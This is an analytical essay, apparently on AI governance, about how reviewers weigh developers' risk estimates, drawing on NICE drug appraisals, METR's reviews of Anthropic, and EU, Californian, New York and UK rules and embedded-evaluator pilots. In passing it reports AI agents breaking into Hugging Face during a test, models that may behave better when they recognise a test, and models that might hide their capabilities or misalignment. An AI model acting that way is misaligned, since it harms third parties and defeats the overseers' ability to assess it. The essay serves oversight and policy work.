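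An outsider can do little with the headline figure, as Cotra's attempt to interpret the result shows. Progress comes from better algorithms and from more computing power for training. If only the algorithms are improving faster, they must improve perhaps 2.5 to 3 times as fast to double overall progress. Researchers also need computing power to run experiments, so in a simple model their work must speed up by the square of that factor, or about 6 to 9 times. Cotra widens the range to 4 to 9 times to allow for uncertainty, then raises the estimate to about 10 because new ideas get harder to find.

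The squaring makes the answer very sensitive to the starting figure. METR said that an overall speed-up of 1.3 or 3 would not have surprised it. By the same reasoning, before the adjustment for harder ideas, 1.3 implies that researchers work about 2 to 2.6 times as fast, and 3 implies 16 to 25 times. METR had private evidence that helped it choose between such possibilities, but everyone else has to trust its judgement or guess.

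Redaction on this scale is not inevitable. For its *Frontier Risk Report* earlier in 2026, which covered four developers, METR said that nobody had redacted anything important to its conclusions, except where it noted otherwise. The subject probably explains much of the difference. METR was examining whether AI agents might misbehave inside the companies, while evidence about the speed of research comes close to describing how to do research faster.

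### Evidence or verdicts

Six weeks earlier, Cotra (2026) had argued in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that outside investigators should publish as much as possible of the evidence behind their conclusions. Readers would still have to trust an evaluator not to lie, but they would not have to trust its judgement on difficult scientific questions. Cotra thinks publishing the evidence matters more than checking developers' claims, because most of those claims are too vague to prove or disprove. The claim "Not yet by a factor of 2" is more precise than most, but it was still compatible with a one in three chance of being wrong.

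Cotra expects three benefits. Developers would learn about one another's safety methods in enough detail to copy them, which rarely happens privately because sharing such details with a competitor is legally and socially awkward. Scientists outside the industry, who have less to gain from moving fast, could join the debate about safety standards. Finally, the public could judge the evaluators. If an evaluator publishes only a verdict, nobody can tell a thorough investigation from a lenient one, and a developer could shop around for the most lenient evaluator.

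Cotra accepts that disclosure has limits. METR published an appendix on the methods of its own investigation into the Hugging Face break-in, in which OpenAI's agents attacked another company during a test, but it did not publish the prompts or code. Investigators are short of time, and companies will always have some secrets worth keeping.

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) argues for confidential review. The company says it wants to be publicly accountable but can't publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help malicious actors and some, such as details of computing power and training, is commercially sensitive. It therefore gives evaluators extensive access and lets them publish evidence and reasoned conclusions. It has begun to give a METR team access similar to an employee's, and says evaluators should hold no shares in the company they assess.

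Confidentiality has several advantages. A company that knew everything would be published might write less down or hand over less. The private August report was franker than the public one, perhaps because its writers expected few people to read it. Secrecy can also serve safety directly, since publishing a way to speed up AI research would hasten what METR is worried about. Without confidential review, the public might never have learned that the two versions differed.

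But the company has both safety and commercial reasons to make the same redactions, and an outsider can't tell which reason led to a particular one. A reviewer who sees both the redacted and unredacted versions can help. For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic shared both drafts, so METR could see what readers would miss. A regulator could go further and use NICE's checklist, with the company giving a reason for each redaction that the reviewer can accept or dispute.

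Confidential review and open evidence also suit different parts of the record. The dossier for a question about research speed may well need to stay private because it contains the training metrics, but the experts' answers usually don't need to. After Anthropic's earlier staff survey on productivity, Redwood Research similarly asked the company to state its own view precisely and explain it, even if it had to redact some of the evidence. Redwood also asked the company to say so if it regarded a survey as a low-effort exercise.

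By this standard, Anthropic could have published its central estimate and its doubts in August. Its admission that the speed-up might already exceed a factor of two would not help a competitor train a model. The admission became public in November, after METR's investigation. Anthropic could have redacted it but evidently saw no need to.

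## How reviewers test a sponsor's estimate and decide its weight

A complete record lets a reviewer see how a company arrived at an estimate, but the reviewer still has to decide how far to rely on it. NICE often faces this decision because companies tend to apply for NHS funding while many of their trial patients are still alive, so they have to forecast how long those patients will live.

### One estimate's route through NICE

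Suppose a company has a one-off cancer treatment that costs the NHS £90,000 more per patient than the standard treatment. The standard treatment cures 10% of patients. The new treatment's trial has run for only two years, so the company asks a panel of doctors what share of patients it will cure, and they agree on 40%. NICE measures benefits in quality-adjusted life years (QALYs), where one QALY is a year of life in full health. If each cure is worth 15 QALYs, curing an extra 30% of patients adds 0.3 × 15 = 4.5 QALYs per patient, so the new treatment costs £90,000 ÷ 4.5 = £20,000 per extra QALY.

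The company submits this figure with the economic model that produced it. The external assessment group studies both and sends the company clarification questions. It might ask for each doctor's private answer, the number of doctors who declined to take part, or a version of the model that uses a different survival curve.

The group then changes the assumptions in the model to see how the cost per QALY changes. Its clinical advisers might think a cure rate of 30% more realistic, which would raise the cost to £30,000 per QALY. At 25% it would be £40,000. The group can also start from the most the NHS is willing to pay per QALY and calculate the cure rate needed to justify the price. If the limit is £30,000, the treatment must cure at least 30% of patients. Committee members who can't choose between 35% and 40% may still be confident that the true figure is above 30%.

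The committee considers both sets of figures and decides which assumptions it prefers. It may accept some of the company's and some of the assessment group's. If it isn't ready to recommend the treatment without restrictions, it normally publishes a draft for comment, and the company can respond with new analyses or a lower price.

If doubts remain, the committee can restrict the treatment to the patients who seem likely to benefit most. It can also recommend temporary funding, which NICE calls managed access. The NHS then pays for the treatment for up to five years while the company and hospitals collect more data. NICE then decides again. It offers managed access only if the treatment could plausibly prove cost-effective and the new data could plausibly resolve the doubts.

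*The type and impact of Evidence Review Group (ERG) exploratory analyses* (Carroll, Kaltenthaler, Hill-McManus and colleagues, 2017) describes a dispute over a judgement in an appraisal of trastuzumab for stomach cancer. The company assumed that doctors would check patients' hearts more often if they were taking epirubicin, a drug in the standard treatment, than if they were taking trastuzumab. The assessment group's clinical advisers thought doctors might not routinely do these checks for epirubicin. When the group assumed equal monitoring for both drugs, the cost of trastuzumab rose to £50,816 per QALY. Changing three assumptions together raised it to £66,982. NICE eventually recommended the drug only for patients whose tumours had high levels of HER2, the protein it targets.

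### A leukaemia treatment that NICE assessed twice

Tisagenlecleucel, which Novartis sells as Kymriah, treats a childhood leukaemia. Doctors collect some of the patient's immune cells, a laboratory alters them to attack the cancer, and the doctors return them in a single infusion. The UK list price is £282,000. In the main trial, 76% of the 75 children and young adults were alive after a year, but whether the treatment was worth its price depended on how many would survive much longer.

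Novartis funded a structured elicitation on this question, described in *Integrating expert opinion with clinical trial data to extrapolate long-term survival* (2019) by Cope, Ayers and colleagues. Seven specialists used a web application based on the Sheffield method to estimate survival two, three, four and five years after treatment. The trial data alone left long-term survival very uncertain, because different survival curves gave very different forecasts. After the researchers added the experts' estimates, the curve that the experts thought most appropriate predicted that more than half of patients would survive five years.

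In December 2018 NICE recommended the treatment for people aged up to 25 through the Cancer Drugs Fund, which pays for promising cancer drugs while more evidence is collected. NICE therefore did not have to base a permanent decision on forecasts of this kind. In 2022 Novartis reported that about 55% of the trial's patients were alive after five years. The specialists had been about right, although one good forecast is weak evidence that such panels are reliable.

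NICE assessed the treatment again in 2024, using records of NHS patients and longer follow-up from the trial, and recommended it for routine use. The company's submission included another structured elicitation. In a systematic review covering long-term survival estimates, Forsyth and colleagues (2025) report that the company recruited six clinical experts, who all joined the discussion, but technical problems prevented one from giving an individual estimate. The company collected the experts' declarations of interest, but the public documents don't include them or explain how it chose the experts.

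NICE's committee may have seen fuller documents, but without them an outsider can't tell whether the six experts were typical specialists or the treatment's keenest supporters. The elicitation also explains little of the approval, because by 2024 the trial had already resolved much of the question the experts had faced six years earlier.

A panel drawn from a company's own trial deserves particular care. For cemiplimab, a skin cancer drug, the company recruited nine of its trial investigators as experts and required them to have treated patients with the drug. They probably knew it better than anyone else, but because they had agreed to test it, they may also have been more hopeful about it than other doctors. A reviewer could check for this by asking a few specialists outside the trial the same questions.

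### Four appraisals in 35

Structured elicitation is still rare at NICE. Forsyth and colleagues examined 35 cancer appraisals that NICE published between October 2023 and October 2024, and found that only four used it to estimate long-term survival. All four treatments received positive guidance, but four cases are too few to show whether the elicitation helped.

In the more common informal consultations, a company may show doctors several survival curves and ask which looks most plausible, or ask for a single survival figure and choose the curve closest to it. If the company shows only optimistic curves, the doctors can at best pick the least optimistic one. *Technical Support Document 26* (Oakley, Ren and colleagues, 2025) recommends asking experts for probability distributions instead of asking them to approve curves the company has already selected. NICE funded the document, but its advice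 isn't formal NICE policy.

A company may run a structured elicitation and make little use of the answers. Forsyth and colleagues found that companies and researchers mostly used them as a rough check on a curve they had chosen by other means. A reviewer should therefore find out how the company used an elicited number in its calculation before spending weeks on how the company got it. If replacing the number with a much worse one would leave the result unchanged, flaws in the elicitation hardly matter.

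### What reviewers' own analyses change

Carroll and colleagues studied 100 NICE appraisals from 2009 to 2014 to see what happened when assessment groups reran companies' models with different assumptions. The groups did this in 93 of them, running between 1 and 29 new analyses in each, with an average of about 8.5.

The review groups were mostly testing judgements. In 89% of the 93 reports, the group tried an alternative assumption even though it didn't consider the company's model wrong. Groups corrected a clear error in only 35% of reports, and dealt with departures from NICE's rules or good practice in 18%. The errors could also be trivial. In an appraisal of pemetrexed, a lung cancer drug, fixing an arithmetic mistake raised the cost per QALY from £33,732 to £33,817. It rose to £47,239 when the group dealt with all the issues it had found, so a reviewer who checked only the arithmetic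 would have missed nearly all of the increase.

At least one of these analyses clearly influenced the recommendation in 72% of the drafts and 47% of the final decisions. The share probably fell because companies respond to a negative draft with new analyses, which then replace the assessment group's. Carroll and colleagues counted an influence only when NICE's documents explicitly linked an analysis to the recommendation, so they may have missed some.

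For example, in NICE's appraisal of rivaroxaban, a drug that prevents strokes, the company put the cost at £18,883 per QALY compared with warfarin, the older drug. The assessment group ran 21 analyses of that comparison, and the committee at first accepted that the cost could be as high as £62,568. After further analyses, it settled on a range from £2,870 to £29,500. Although the top of this range is about ten times the bottom, the committee didn't need to narrow it because NICE considered every figure in it good value.

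Across the whole study, NICE recommended the treatment, with or without restrictions, in 14 of 81 drafts and 72 of 100 final decisions. Better evidence was only one reason for the increase. After seeing the draft, 23 companies proposed arrangements that effectively lowered the price, and 15 of them got a better recommendation.

The study shows that reviewers influenced decisions but not whether they improved them, because Carroll and colleagues didn't compare anyone's estimates with how patients later fared. The researchers who extracted the data worked at Sheffield and York, whose own groups had carried out nearly a third of the appraisals. To reduce this conflict of interest, neither team assessed its own reports.

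Drug companies have to give NICE's assessment groups a working economic model, so the groups can change one assumption and see what happens to the conclusion. AI developers typically publish a written argument, which reviewers can't test this way. A regulator could ask developers for a simple spreadsheet that lists the main claims, the confidence in each and the formula that combines them.

### How far can the estimate fall?

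A reviewer could use such a spreadsheet to work backwards on a safety case, as NICE's assessment groups do with the price of a drug. In the fragment that Barrett and colleagues analysed, 99.3% confidence in each of seven claims gave about 95% confidence overall. Suppose that good evidence supports six claims at that level, while the claim that the company would shut its system down in time rests on an expert panel. Suppose also that the claims are independent, that all seven must hold, and that the regulator requires at least 90% confidence in the whole.

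Confidence that all six well-supported claims are true is 0.993^6, or 95.87%. For confidence in the whole to reach 90%, the shutdown claim must therefore be at least 93.9% likely to be true (0.90 ÷ 0.9587). If it is only 90% likely, confidence in the whole falls to about 86%.

The decision depends on whether the correct figure could be below 93.9%, so the reviewer doesn't have to settle whether the panel's 99% should have been 98% or 97%. The panel left 1% for doubt, and the decision would be the same if the doubt should have been about six times as large.

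| Panel's confidence in the shutdown claim | Confidence in the whole | How many times larger the doubt could be |
|---|---|---|
| 99.3% | 95.2% | 8.8 |
| 99% | 94.9% | 6.1 |
| 97% | 93.0% | 2.0 |
| 95% | 91.1% | 1.2 |
| 90% | 86.3% | Already too large |

The reviewer can compare these margins with the biases it suspects. In the example of the twenty experts, a sponsor made the risk look four times lower even though it could only guess at their views. If this panel had understated its doubt by the same factor, a stated 99% should have been 96%, and the case would still pass at 92%. A stated 97% should have been 88%, and the case would fail at 84%.

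The result doesn't depend much on the claims being independent. The doubts about the six claims add up to 4.2 of the 10 percentage points the regulator allows. This leaves 5.8 points for the shutdown claim, which would need 94.2% instead of 93.9%.

It depends far more on the regulator's requirement. Even if the shutdown claim were certain, confidence in the whole case could not exceed 95.9%. A regulator that required 95% overall would need 99.1% confidence in the shutdown claim, which seems more than any panel could justify about the behaviour of executives. The regulator should therefore set the requirement before it sees the panel's answer, or the developer will have a good reason to argue for a requirement that its case already meets.

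### What to do with a doubtful estimate

A reviewer can accept an estimate when the record shows no serious fault, or when correcting the faults could not plausibly change the decision. The reviewer should write down the margin it relied on, because a later version of the safety case may have a smaller one.

Widening the uncertainty makes sense when the experts seem well chosen but more certain than their evidence allows, perhaps because the facilitator pushed them towards agreement. If they gave a range, the reviewer can stretch it and recalculate. If they gave a single probability, the reviewer can allow for the chance that the elicitation was unsound. Suppose the reviewer is 90% sure that it was sound, and would put the shutdown claim at 50% if it was not. The panel's 99% then becomes 0.9 × 99% + 0.1 × 50% = 94.1%, which is barely enough. If the reviewer were only 89% sure, the result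 would be 93.6% and the case would fail.

A specific fault may call for a more cautious value, as long as the reviewer knows which way the fault pushed the answer and has some basis for choosing a new one. If the dossier made it hard to find the incident in which executives took two days to agree, the reviewer could use the private estimates of the experts who knew about it. But reviewers shouldn't routinely mark down every claim. Seven claims at 95% each give only 70% overall, so a reviewer that trimmed every number a little would reject nearly every safety case. Developers would also learn to start with higher numbers.

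If nobody can tell how much a fault changed the estimate, the reviewer could commission a second elicitation. This takes months and many days of experts' time, so it is worth doing only for a claim that could decide the outcome. The reviewer should choose the new experts and keep the first result from them until they have answered. The reviewer should also avoid averaging the two results, since averaging a hand-picked panel with a fair one keeps half the bias.

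Sometimes the reviewer can ask for data instead. The developer could run unannounced shutdown drills, but ten successes in a row would only rule out a success rate below 74%, at the usual 95% confidence level. Supporting 93.9% would take 48 drills without a failure, and supporting 99.3% would take 427. Even then, drills wouldn't show what executives would do with revenue at stake. But if they showed that engineers need less than two hours to complete a shutdown once they have an order, the experts would only have to judge how long the executives would take to give it.

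Cotra would have outside investigators come up with their own hypotheses about risk and look for inventive ways to test them. This might reveal a problem that none of the developer's claims cover, whereas a second panel would only answer the developer's question again.

Refusal is appropriate when the claim is essential, the margin is too small, and nobody can improve the evidence in time, or when the developer withholds the record. A reviewer can refuse without concluding that the system is dangerous, just as the FDA can tell a food company that its GRAS notice doesn't justify its conclusion without finding the ingredient unsafe. NICE's committees also decline to accept a number when the evidence is too weak. In 38% of the drafts that Carroll and colleagues examined, the committee named no preferred cost-effectiveness figure. A refusal may also prompt the company to produce better evidence,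 since further work followed 60 of the 81 drafts.

### Mistakes that the NHS can undo

NICE could risk recommending the leukaemia treatment because it could reverse the decision. If survival had turned out to be poor, the NHS would have wasted money and some patients might have missed a better option, but NICE could have withdrawn the treatment from new patients. A medicines regulator has also normally judged a drug's safety before NICE recommends it, so the uncertainty NICE tolerates is mostly about value for money.

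NICE also makes many decisions a year, so if it is too generous to one drug and too strict with another, the errors partly cancel out across the health budget. But cautious decisions about many AI models would not make up for a catastrophe caused by another.

Temporary funding works because the missing evidence eventually arrives. In the leukaemia trial, it was informative whether or not patients survived for five years. A regulator would learn much less from five years without an AI catastrophe, because that record is compatible, at the 95% confidence level, with a yearly risk of up to 45%. The developer would also have replaced the model several times by then. Near misses, such as when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test, are more useful, but a reviewer can learn only from those that somebody notices.

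A developer can withdraw a model that runs only on its own servers, or release it first to a small group of users. Provisional approval therefore makes sense for harms that build up gradually and visibly, such as an increase in routine fraud. It makes much less sense for a model whose weights (the numbers that make it work) anyone can download, since nobody can recall the copies. It also makes much less sense for a model that may be hiding what it can do, because a safe model and a deceptive one would both get through the provisional period without trouble.

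For each claim that rests on judgement, a reviewer could ask whether anyone would discover in time that it was false, and whether the developer could then undo the damage. If the answer to either question is no, a promise of later data shouldn't count towards approval. A developer can respond to doubt by limiting who uses the model or what the model has permission to do, which reduces the possible harm. It can't compensate by cutting its price, as a drug company can.

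### Agreeing with the rating but not the argument

A reviewer can accept a conclusion but reject much of the case for it, as METR did in its October 2026 review of Anthropic's August misalignment section. Jurkovic and colleagues agreed that the risk was probably low, but called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". METR had reached a similarly mixed verdict in May on the evidence from Anthropic's staff survey. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Mowshowitz (2026) summed up the October review by saying that METR questioned the methodology but affirmed that the risk was low.

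Anthropic judged it "very unlikely" that its models were severely misaligned across most situations without anyone knowing. This was one of its main claims, and to accept it readers had to combine four weaker ones. Anthropic claimed that experience with earlier models and its alignment tests each made such misalignment "unlikely". It claimed that experiments in which researchers deliberately trained models badly, and an examination of how it had trained these particular models, each made it "somewhat unlikely".

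Whether these four lines of evidence justify "very unlikely" depends on how independent they are. Suppose a reader starts out thinking hidden misalignment is 50% likely. Alone, a line of evidence rated "unlikely" would lower that to 20%, and one rated "somewhat unlikely" would lower it to 35%. If the four are independent, together they lower it to about 2%. But they may all depend on the assumption that a misaligned model would have revealed itself. If so, the four together may lower the probability little further than the strongest one alone, which leaves it near 20%.

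METR could agree with the overall risk rating without settling how likely hidden misalignment was, because METR relied mainly on the models' limited capabilities. Suppose a misaligned model had only a 1 in 1,000 chance of being able to cause a catastrophe. The overall risk would be 1 in 50,000 if the probability of hidden misalignment were 2%, and 1 in 5,000 if it were 20%. A reviewer might call both risks low. If a later model had a 1 in 10 chance of being able to cause a catastrophe, the same two probabilities would give risks of 1 in 500 and 1 in 50. Regulators should therefore state when an approval depends on limited capabilities, and make that approval lapse when a more capable model arrives.

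METR's verdict was itself an expert judgement, made under conditions that a reviewer would question. Jurkovic and colleagues based it solely on Anthropic's internal version of the report and described their review as "relatively lightweight". They did not have the employee-like access that Anthropic had announced five days earlier. They presumably also saw the company's rating before choosing their own, which risks anchoring.

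Anthropic had the right to veto the review or redact any part of it. It removed nothing, and METR says its conclusions didn't change before publication. That is reassuring about this review, but even an unused veto can mislead readers, because they would never hear about a review the company had blocked. METR expects different terms in future.

METR also saw examples that Anthropic had left out of the public report, and these led it to think that the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Readers have to take METR's word for this, but the private evidence made METR more critical of Anthropic, and a captured reviewer would report the opposite.

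METR also wasn't confident that its methods would have detected a higher risk, which limits how much its agreement should raise a reader's confidence. Suppose METR would say "low" 95% of the time when the risk really is low, and 50% of the time when it isn't. A reader who was 67% sure that the risk was low before reading the review should be only about 79% sure afterwards.

Evidence that doesn't come from the developer can give a reviewer's agreement more weight. In an earlier review of Anthropic's sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6, METR (2026) considered several of the supporting claims weak but agreed that the risk was very low. METR drew on its own measurements of the length of software tasks the model could complete, and on weeks of public use without major incidents. Other researchers can repeat the measurements, but the weeks of public use are weaker evidence because they only show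 that nobody noticed a major incident.

NICE doesn't treat its assessment groups as the final authority either. The company can point out factual errors in the group's report, the committee can reject the group's assumptions, and companies and patient groups can appeal against the final recommendation. An AI regulator could add checks from structured elicitation. For example, each of METR's reviewers could write down a probability for each main claim before seeing the developer's rating or hearing from colleagues, and METR could publish the spread of their answers.

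The regulator could also give the same private report to a second evaluator that hadn't seen METR's answer, and compare their reasons as well as their ratings. If the second evaluator also said "low" but relied on safeguards that METR had discounted, the regulator would know that at least one evaluator had misjudged those safeguards. It could then investigate them before the next model made them more important.

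## What laws and company agreements let AI reviewers demand

METR could compare Anthropic's private report with the public one because Anthropic chose to share it. A regulator that wants to audit a developer's expert panel needs a firmer basis than voluntary sharing. By December 2026, the European Union and two American states had passed laws on frontier AI, and some developers had begun to let evaluators work in their offices. The laws give officials a right to certain documents. The company agreements let evaluators see the work much more closely, on terms the company has accepted.

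| | Who reviews | What they may see | Can they question the experts? | What can follow a bad finding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| European Union | The European Commission's AI Office, which can appoint outside experts | Model reports, other documents it requests, and the model itself | It can question the company, but has no express power to summon individuals | Fines, and demands to reduce a risk or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model |
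| California | The Office of Emergency Services receives reports and the attorney general enforces the law | Published reports, incident reports and confidential summaries of risks from internal use | Only through a legal investigation or lawsuit | Up to $1 million per violation |
| New York, from 1 January 2027 | A new office in the Department of Financial Services, with the attorney general enforcing the law | Published reports and incident reports | Only through a legal investigation or lawsuit | Up to $1 million, then up to $3 million for later violations |
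| United Kingdom | The AI Security Institute | Whatever the company agrees to share | Only if the company agrees | The institute can advise ministers and publish, but can't order anything |

None of the four sets rules for expert elicitation.

### The EU can ask for the record

The EU's AI Act puts extra duties on companies whose general-purpose models pose "systemic risk", which the law presumes for any model trained with more than 10^25 calculations. These companies must assess and reduce those risks. The safety and security chapter of the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, describes one way to comply. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI signed the whole code, and xAI signed only this chapter. Meta declined to sign, so it must show that it complies in another way.

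Signatories must give the AI Office a report on each model by the time they release it in the EU, redacting only what national security law requires. They must also have qualified outsiders evaluate the model, unless it is at least as safe as one that has already been through the process, or they looked early for a suitable evaluator and couldn't find one. The code's example of a proper search is a public call open for 20 business days.

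The code comes closer to covering expert elicitation than any of the American laws. It lists expert interviews and panels among the ways a company can gather information about a risk, and it requires an estimate of how likely and how severe the harm would be. But that estimate can be anything from a probability distribution to a single word such as "moderate". The code also has no rules for choosing a panel, wording its questions or combining its answers. A company could hire outsiders who test the model thoroughly but never examine the expert panel's work.

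The AI Office has had full enforcement powers since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents from a company. If those aren't enough to determine whether the company complies, it can test the model itself through an API or other technical means, including access to source code. It can fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can also fine a company for supplying incomplete or misleading information.

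These powers offer the best legal route to the record of an elicitation. The AI Office could ask for the invitations, the questionnaire and each expert's first answer. However, it can't obtain answers that nobody wrote down, and the code doesn't require companies to keep a record of the answers. The AI Office could fix this fairly easily by publishing a list of the records it expects to see whenever a model report relies on a panel.

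### California and New York rely on disclosure

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies most of its duties to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish a safety framework and, with each new frontier model, a summary of their assessment of catastrophic risk. They must also disclose how much they involved outside evaluators, but a developer that used none can comply by saying so.

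The law goes further than the EU's by requiring large developers to send the state summaries, normally every three months, of their assessments of catastrophic risk from using their own models internally. The EU's duties mostly begin once a model is on the market. Anthropic's strongest models have spent months in internal use, so these summaries could cover the period when outsiders know least. But if an assessment itself summarises an expert panel, the state would see the experts' answers only after they had been summarised twice.

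SB 53 also has a redaction rule much like NICE's checklist. A developer may remove trade secrets and details that would endanger security, but it must describe and justify what it removed as far as those concerns allow. It must also keep the unredacted version for five years, so the attorney general could still obtain it if a dispute arose later.

SB 53 forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless they were reasonable and made in good faith. A developer might well break the law if it wrote that its experts agreed a model was safe after dropping the two who disagreed. A developer that asked its experts a leading question and reported their answers accurately probably wouldn't break it, although the resulting estimate might be just as wrong. The law also protects employees who work on catastrophic risks if they report a violation.

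New York's RAISE Act, amended in 2026 to follow California's approach, takes effect on 1 January 2027. Developers will have 72 hours to report a safety incident. California allows 15 days, or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger. New York's new office will publish annual reports and can write further rules, so it could in principle set standards for expert panels without a new law.

Neither state requires a developer to get approval before releasing a model, and the penalties are small for the largest companies. A developer with annual revenue of $50 billion earns $1 million about every ten minutes. The EU could fine the same company up to $1.5 billion.

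### Britain's institute works by consent

The UK's AI Security Institute employs some of the most experienced government testers in the world, and developers often let it test models before release. But it has no legal power to demand a model, a document or an interview, so developers can decline its requests. It also can't delay a release.

This seems unlikely to change soon. Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) reports that Andy Burnham, the prime minister, wants international principles to come before a dedicated British AI law. Working by consent has advantages, since companies may share more with a technical partner than with an enforcer. But companies are most likely to withhold the records that make them look bad, which are the records a reviewer of expert judgement most needs.

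### Anthropic's terms, before and after October

Anthropic's policy requires outside review only in narrow circumstances, but in practice the company has gone further. For the 2025 sabotage review, METR received internal documents and written answers, and interviewed key employees. For its review of the February 2026 section on automated R&D, METR saw a draft of Anthropic's internal review and five passages missing from the section's public version, and the company answered more than two dozen questions.

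METR could therefore question some of the people who had made the judgements. In return, it agreed that Anthropic could veto publication of some of METR's reviews, including the October 2026 review on misalignment. A NICE assessment group would not accept this condition from a drug company.

Under new terms that Anthropic announced on 15 October, six METR evaluators would work at the company with access comparable to an employee's, and Anthropic could not veto their conclusions, according to *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026). *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that the company supplies their equipment and workspace and lets them use internal tools. Anthropic can still require them to redact certain sensitive findings.

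METR had published its own approach to risk assessment the day before, and it doesn't insist on a right to publish everything. For the assessments it released in November, METR secured the right to disclose whether Anthropic had redacted anything and whether METR's findings depended significantly on the redacted material. Anthropic then removed most of the key evidence about research speed. Giving up the veto was still a real concession, because a company with a veto can block an unfavourable review entirely, while redactions leave a verdict that people can ask about.

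METR also reviews redactions. When it examined the sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6, METR (2026) compared the original with the public version and judged Anthropic's redactions against four criteria, including how much the company had removed. A regulator could publish similar criteria in advance and apply them to every developer.

Besides METR, Anthropic works with two other evaluators, SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture, and is in early talks with other organisations, including Hugging Face. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, reports that Anthropic will pay Accenture for the work, and that Anthropic said when announcing this that pooled or government funding would be better. Because Anthropic will be paying it, Accenture has the same incentive as the consultancies that drug companies hire.

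### OpenAI's narrower pilot

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised in September 2026 that independent evaluators would have "employee-like access". In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced assessments by four organisations, each with a defined task: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run (training by trial and reward) and can set its own priorities within the agreed access.

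*Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, published by the nonprofit Transluce, sets out unusually clear terms for six weeks of work on OpenAI's tests for deception and similar behaviour. Transluce's staff can read safety case documents, transcripts from earlier training and testing, and the raw reasoning that models write before they answer. They can ask for more material, but OpenAI decides whether to provide it. OpenAI also approves which Transluce employees take part, and Transluce can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally.

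The terms protect Transluce in other ways. It takes no payment, although OpenAI covers the computing costs. It will disclose which requests OpenAI refused and how the refusals affected its conclusions. The public won't see findings about internal models, but an oversight committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the full report. The committee can also hear complaints about access.

Apollo Research has a team of six at OpenAI for four months. Under a restriction that bears directly on expert judgement, Apollo can't publish information based on conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to attest, Apollo can disclose the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions.

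This rule works reasonably well for facts but badly for opinions. If an engineer mentions that a monitor was off for a week, Apollo can look for the logs. In the shutdown example, an engineer might tell an assessor, "I don't think they'd really switch it off." No log would confirm this, and the company whose executives the engineer doubts would decide whether the assessor could publish it. An assessor could avoid this by agreeing beforehand to publish anonymous probabilities from staff without the company approving each answer.

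Assessors may never hear the expert opinion. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that if an employee who isn't on an approved list contacts Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, complained that no assessor could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages and that only two of the four organisations seemed free to talk to staff. Tomek Korbak, a safety researcher whom OpenAI had fired, called Altman's promise "an awkward overpromise" that the company wanted to abandon quietly.

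OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for embedded evaluation and that it expects to deepen the relationships. It also said assessors can ask to speak to people who aren't on the list. Mowshowitz welcomed the pilot because it was voluntary, but agreed that it fell short of Altman's pledge.

Both companies also signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which developers pledged to partner with independent outside auditors or evaluators. OpenAI presents its pilot as meeting that commitment, and Mowshowitz finds that claim plausible. If a six-week project with approved staff is enough to meet the commitment, the accord guarantees reviewers very little.

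Google's closest equivalent is METR's pilot in early 2026, which also included Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal model, including the model's raw reasoning, and to private information about how the company used and monitored AI. METR wrote a private report for each company and a public report, which could include non-public details only with the companies' approval. METR designed the exercise to be repeated at intervals rather than timed to releases, which suits risks that arise while a model is still in internal use.

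Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) similarly argues for embedding evaluators because testing a finished model could not have caught the problem behind the Hugging Face break-in, which arose much earlier in development. Apollo had an interest in this conclusion because it hoped to do embedded evaluations itself, but the argument is sound and also applies to observers of expert panels.

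### Are the evaluators independent enough?

Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not, because METR has too few staff, is too close to the people it assesses, and has no authority that Anthropic can't revoke. METR disclosed that some of its staff have "strong social ties" to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a shared research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges points out that an accountant who had lived with or dated someone at a company would normally have to stay away from its audit.

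Gyges also criticises a comparison that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, drew in September between embedded evaluators and the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks. A bank can't remove its supervisor, whereas Anthropic could end METR's access and the main consequence would be embarrassment.

But the evidence that METR has been lenient with Anthropic is weak. In its review of the Opus 4.6 sabotage report, METR (2026) questioned the company's alignment tests, one of its most important pieces of evidence, because the model might have behaved better when it recognised a test. METR had also found minor misbehaviour that the tests missed. In November, METR thought it plausible that Anthropic's models had already crossed a warning threshold, which was awkward for a company preparing to sell shares.

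Such criticism shows that METR is willing to disagree in public. But in most of its reviews, METR has agreed with Anthropic's overall risk ratings or come close to them, perhaps because the ratings were right. The criticism therefore can't show how METR would behave if it had to call a friend's work dangerous enough to stop.

Unpaid work doesn't make METR fully independent either. It has no future contracts to protect, but it would struggle to do its research and evaluations without the access and free usage that developers provide. Evaluators who charge no fees also depend on donors, which makes it difficult to hire enough people to examine several companies that each release a model every few weeks.

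Mowshowitz thinks the role of another evaluator, Goodfire, at OpenAI looks like contract work, because its findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers. Mowshowitz also cites a report that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down.

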